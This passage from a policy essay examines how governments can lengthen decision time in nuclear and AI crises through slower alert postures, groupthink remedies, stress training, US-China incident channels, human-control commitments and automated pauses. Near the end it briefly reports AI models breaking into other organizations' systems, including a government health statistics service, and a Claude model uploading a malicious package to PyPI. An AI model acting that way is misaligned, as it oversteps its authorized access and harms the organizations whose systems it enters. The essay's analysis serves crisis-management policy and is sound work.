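A president with ten minutes to decide can consider only a few scenarios, however many an AI generates. Governments can try to lengthen that time or help advisers use it better. They can also identify ambiguous events sooner and keep software from acting before a person has judged the situation.

### More time to decide

Giving up launch on warning would help most. A president who is willing to retaliate after the enemy's warheads land no longer has to decide within minutes. The decision can then wait for as long as the country's remaining weapons, and the people who can order their use, survive and stay in contact.

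Submarines make it possible to wait before retaliating because an enemy can't easily find them at sea, whereas it knows where the missile silos are. Suppose a country has 400 warheads on land and 700 on submarines at sea, and a surprise attack would destroy 90 percent of those on land. If the country launches on warning, it can retaliate with 1,100 warheads. If it waits until the attack has hit, it has 740. Waiting leaves it with about a third fewer warheads, but a failed computer chip can't lead it to start a nuclear war.

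Supporters of launch on warning object that waiting weakens deterrence. An enemy that expects the missiles to stay in their silos may be more tempted to attack. It might also hope to kill the president and cut communications, so that the submarines never receive an order. The usual reply is that no sane government would risk its cities by assuming that every backup would fail, or that the president would really wait. That seems to answer the worry about losing warheads. The worry about communications is more serious, but it is a reason to build sturdier command posts and set clear rules of succession.

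Some countries have kept nuclear forces that take longer to launch. Britain announced in 1998 that its missile submarine on patrol would normally need several days' notice to fire. China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles for decades, though the Pentagon reports that China is now building the ability to launch on warning. The absence of a nuclear attack on either country is weak evidence that slower forces are safe, because countries with faster forces have not suffered one either.

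Governments can also lower alert levels, which makes weapons physically slower to use. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 land-based missiles off alert, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev took about 500 missiles off alert in reply. During the false alarm of June 1980, bomber crews had started their engines within minutes, but after Bush's order they no longer waited beside loaded planes.

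Both sides may rush to restore their alert levels in a crisis. If missiles take a day to prepare, a frightened government may start early to avoid finishing second, much as Europe's armies did in 1914. Submarines at sea reduce this danger because the side that finishes second can still retaliate.

Holsti wondered whether the ability to delay a response would have changed the outcome in 1914. He argued in a footnote that this ability helps only if leaders expect to gain more by waiting than by acting immediately, and believe that their adversaries do too. Leaders in 1914 increasingly feared a crippling first blow, so they saw little to gain by waiting.

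By the same reasoning, Russia might keep its missiles ready even if the United States gave up launch on warning, because Russia could not verify what an American president would do. The change would still help, because an American false alarm could no longer cause a launch within minutes, although a Russian one still might.

### Criticism and second thoughts

In *Groupthink*, Janis recommended that leaders keep their opinions to themselves at the start of a discussion and invite outside experts to challenge the group. After reaching a preliminary decision, the group should hold a "second-chance" meeting at which everyone states any remaining doubts. Kennedy used some of these methods during the missile crisis. For example, he stayed away from several of his advisers' meetings so that they would speak more freely.

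The best-supported of these remedies is for the leader to withhold an opinion. In experiments, groups discussed fewer solutions when their leaders pushed a view. Withholding an opinion also takes no extra time, since the mayor with ten minutes can ask "What should we do?" as quickly as she can announce that everyone is going to the school.

The other remedies need more time, because an outside expert has to learn the facts and a second-chance meeting works best after people have slept. The mayor could spend one of her ten minutes asking what would make the plan a mistake, but the experiments on groupthink did not test anything that short. Janis acknowledged that a long debate can be dangerous when a crisis is growing quickly, and that outsiders may leak secrets. George added that a leader who is too afraid of depending on advisers may overcompensate and lose the help of competent ones.

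Many people also recommend appointing a devil's advocate to argue against the group's plan. In a 1986 experiment with business cases, David Schweiger and colleagues found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought agreement, though their members were less satisfied. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed. The real dissenters led others to think more originally, while the devil's advocates tended to make people think of more arguments for what they already believed.

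George also had doubts about devil's advocates, partly because of accounts of the Vietnam War by people who had worked for Lyndon Johnson. One of them, James Thomson, described how the administration "domesticated" its dissenters. George Ball, a senior diplomat who opposed escalation, became its in-house devil's advocate. His colleagues heard him out, felt they had considered the other side, and carried on. Being labelled a devil's advocate can therefore make even a sincere dissenter easier to ignore.

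Asking for disagreement that already exists may be more useful. For example, a standing rule that ships must report a conflicting identification would have required Commander Carlson to tell the *Vincennes* that he thought the plane was an airliner, which would have taken only one radio message. The rule might also have added traffic to a crowded network, so it would need to apply only when someone is about to fire.

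George doubted that one set of procedures could suit every president. Franklin Roosevelt, for example, was freewheeling and often seemed impulsive, while Richard Nixon was orderly and compulsive. But some advice applies to any leader, such as getting enough sleep. George wanted top officials' doctors to watch for exhaustion in long crises and advise on sleeping pills and amphetamines.

### Practice under stress

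New leaders may have to manage a crisis without having seen one before. George therefore suggested training and rehearsal exercises to pass on what earlier administrations had learned. In 1983 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger took part in Proud Prophet, a secret war game that used real American plans. According to the political scientist Paul Bracken, it ended in a simulated nuclear war that killed half a billion people, and officials afterwards dropped several ideas about using nuclear weapons early. This is a good argument for rehearsing, but one game can't show that leaders who rehearse make better decisions.

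There is more evidence about training people to cope with stress. In stress inoculation training, people learn how stress affects them, practice ways of controlling it, and then use them under gradually increasing pressure. In 1996 Teri Saunders and colleagues pooled 37 studies with 1,837 participants. Training correlated at about 0.51 with lower performance anxiety and 0.30 with better performance.

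If the trained and untrained groups were the same size, a correlation of 0.30 means the average trained person did about as well as someone at the 73rd percentile of the untrained group. This gain is larger than the harm stress did to memory and flexibility in the experiments that Shields and colleagues pooled. But the two sets of studies used different tasks, and much of the training research deals with ordinary pressures such as exams and public speaking.

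To be of much use to leaders, training must also work in emergencies they haven't practiced. In 2001 James Driskell, Joan Johnston and Eduardo Salas tested this by giving trained people a new source of stress or a new task, and the benefits carried over in both cases. These changes in stress or task were fairly small, though, compared with the step from a laboratory task to a missile warning.

The US Navy started a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress in 1990 because of the *Vincennes* shootdown. As part of it, Marvin Cohen and colleagues taught officers to treat their view of an approaching plane as a story that could be wrong. The officers learned to check first whether they had time to question the story. If they did, they looked for evidence that didn't fit, then imagined that the story was false and explained how that could be. Trained officers noticed more conflicting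 evidence and thought of more alternative explanations than untrained ones.

Other researchers in the program built a display that showed the evidence for and against each interpretation of a plane's intentions. In simulations, experienced officers using it identified more of the important contacts early and asked fewer clarifying questions. They also took more defensive action against planes that were a real threat, which matters because a ship could avoid every mistaken shootdown by never firing.

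All of these results come from classrooms and simulators, and it is hard to tell whether the program prevented any real shootdowns. In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which has the same type of radar and missile system as the *Vincennes*, mistakenly shot down an American jet over the Red Sea. The shootdown shows that the problem remains, though one error among thousands of decisions doesn't prove that the training failed.

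Exercises have risks too. Simulation software caused the false alarm of November 1979. In November 1983, some Soviet officials may have feared that a NATO exercise called Able Archer was cover for a real attack, though historians disagree about how seriously they took that possibility.

### Messages between governments

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. Khrushchev had his final offer read out on Moscow radio to save time. The two governments set up a direct teletype line, the hotline, the following year.

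The hotline proved useful during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, American carriers sent planes toward the ship, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet leaders why before they had to guess.

In 1971 the two countries also agreed that each would notify the other immediately if its warning system detected unidentified objects, or showed signs of interference, in a way that could create a risk of nuclear war. That agreement is a useful model for AI incidents because it covers events that the reporting government may not yet understand.

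But a communication channel helps only if people use it. The Indian and Pakistani armies had a hotline in 2022, yet Pakistan complained that India had not immediately told it about the missile India fired by accident. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart. A message can also fail to reach the people who need it, as Norway's notice about its research rocket did in 1995.

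By late 2026 the United States and China had agreed to create a channel for AI incidents but had said little about how it would work. Their trade negotiations that September included a dialogue on AI for the first time, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026). American officials announced plans for an incident line before Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

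After the summit, both governments confirmed the agreement. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces.

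The U.S.-China channel for AI incidents was still a plan when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about it on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel, which incidents the two sides would have to report, or what either should do after a warning. It also cited Christopher LaRoche's argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared answers to these questions, one side could still mistake a technical event for an attack.

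These details matter because governments sometimes agree on such arrangements and never complete them. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a joint center in Moscow for sharing missile warning data, but it never opened.

Even a working channel would not make its messages believable. Suppose an AI from a rival country has broken into a ministry's network, and an official thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. The chances below are invented:

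| What the rival government does | Chance of this after an accident | Chance of this in an attack | Official's new estimate that it was an accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says that it was an accident | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Also shares records that the ministry can check | 60% | 6% | 91% |
| Gives a warning before the ministry notices anything | 20% | 1% | 95% |

An early warning is much more convincing than a simple denial, because an attacker would probably issue a denial too but has little reason to send a warning. A good arrangement would therefore encourage governments to report quickly, even when they know little, and to send the evidence later.

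But governments can only report incidents they know about. In 2026 AI companies sometimes took months to notice that their models had entered other organizations' systems. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI has said that in June one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. Australia is an American ally, but if a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Washington could warn Beijing only after the company had found the problem and told the US government.

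Companies would therefore need to report such incidents to their own governments within hours. That would produce many reports of trivial events, and officials who receive too many may stop paying attention. The reports could also reveal secrets, because a rival can learn what the model can do from a warning about a break-in. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, whom EconoTimes also cites, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

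### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022. Biden and Xi's short statement included no way to check that either side was keeping its word.

Two years later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That principle covers much more than nuclear weapons, but Bessent did not mention them, and the word "major" could exclude a cyber defense that strikes back automatically. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained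 how the understanding will work.

Such a commitment rules out a machine that launches weapons entirely on its own, but it does not guarantee that anyone has time to think. A president who receives an AI's assessment and has two minutes to approve a launch is "involved", and so is an officer who approves a new target every 86 seconds. A stronger commitment would also set a minimum time for review or require evidence from a second sensor, though rivals would struggle to verify either.

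Automation can sometimes reduce the pressure on leaders to act quickly. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which could pass on an order to retaliate if nuclear explosions had cut off contact with Moscow. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to make the final decision. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, argued that it made hasty launches less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation was assured could wait to see whether a warning was real. That argument is plausible, but the system also created a new way for a nuclear war to start by accident. And because the Soviet Union kept it secret, it did nothing to reassure or deter Americans.

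### Pauses and what they cost

Governments can also make automated systems wait before they act. Financial markets have the most experience with this. After the flash crash of 2010, American regulators tightened the rules for automatic pauses. Exchanges now stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent, except late in the trading day. This happened four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread.

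A badly designed pause can make people hurry. In January 2016 China began halting stock trading for 15 minutes when shares fell 5 percent and closing the market for the day when they fell 7 percent. The two limits were so close that investors apparently rushed to sell before the second one took effect. The market closed early twice in four days, and regulators suspended the rule. A military pause has a similar weakness, because an enemy who knows about it can plan to strike while the software is paused.

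When an attack is real, waiting can be deadly, and a ship with a missile one minute away has no time for a ten-minute pause. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate *Stark* tracked an approaching Iraqi plane and radioed it, but did not fire. Two missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

A pause makes more sense for retaliation. Suppose a country's software can strike back at whoever seems to be attacking its power grid. A real attacker does 2 units of damage for each minute the software waits, so a ten-minute pause allows 20 units. Striking the wrong country does 500 units of damage. Assume for now that ten minutes is enough to catch every mistake.

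This example assumes that pausing causes 20 units of harm when an alarm points to the right country and prevents 500 when it points to the wrong one. If one alarm in ten is wrong, pausing causes an average of 0.9 × 20 = 18 units of harm per alarm and prevents 0.1 × 500 = 50. If only one in a hundred is wrong, it causes about 20 units and prevents 5. The pause is worthwhile if more than 20 ÷ 520, or about 4 percent, of alarms are wrong.

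But a ten-minute pause would rarely be long enough to find out who was behind an attack. OpenAI and Hugging Face needed several days in July 2026. If one alarm in ten is wrong and people can catch only one mistake in five during the pause, it would save 10 units instead of 50, which is less than the 18 lost by waiting. With a longer pause, people would catch more mistakes, but a real attacker could do more damage.

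The country could avoid most of this dilemma by letting the software block the attack immediately and leaving retaliation to people. The security software that removed a Claude model's malicious package from PyPI worked this way, and it didn't have to identify whose model had uploaded the package. Blocking can also do harm, such as cutting off a hospital by mistake, but an engineer can reconnect it as soon as someone notices.
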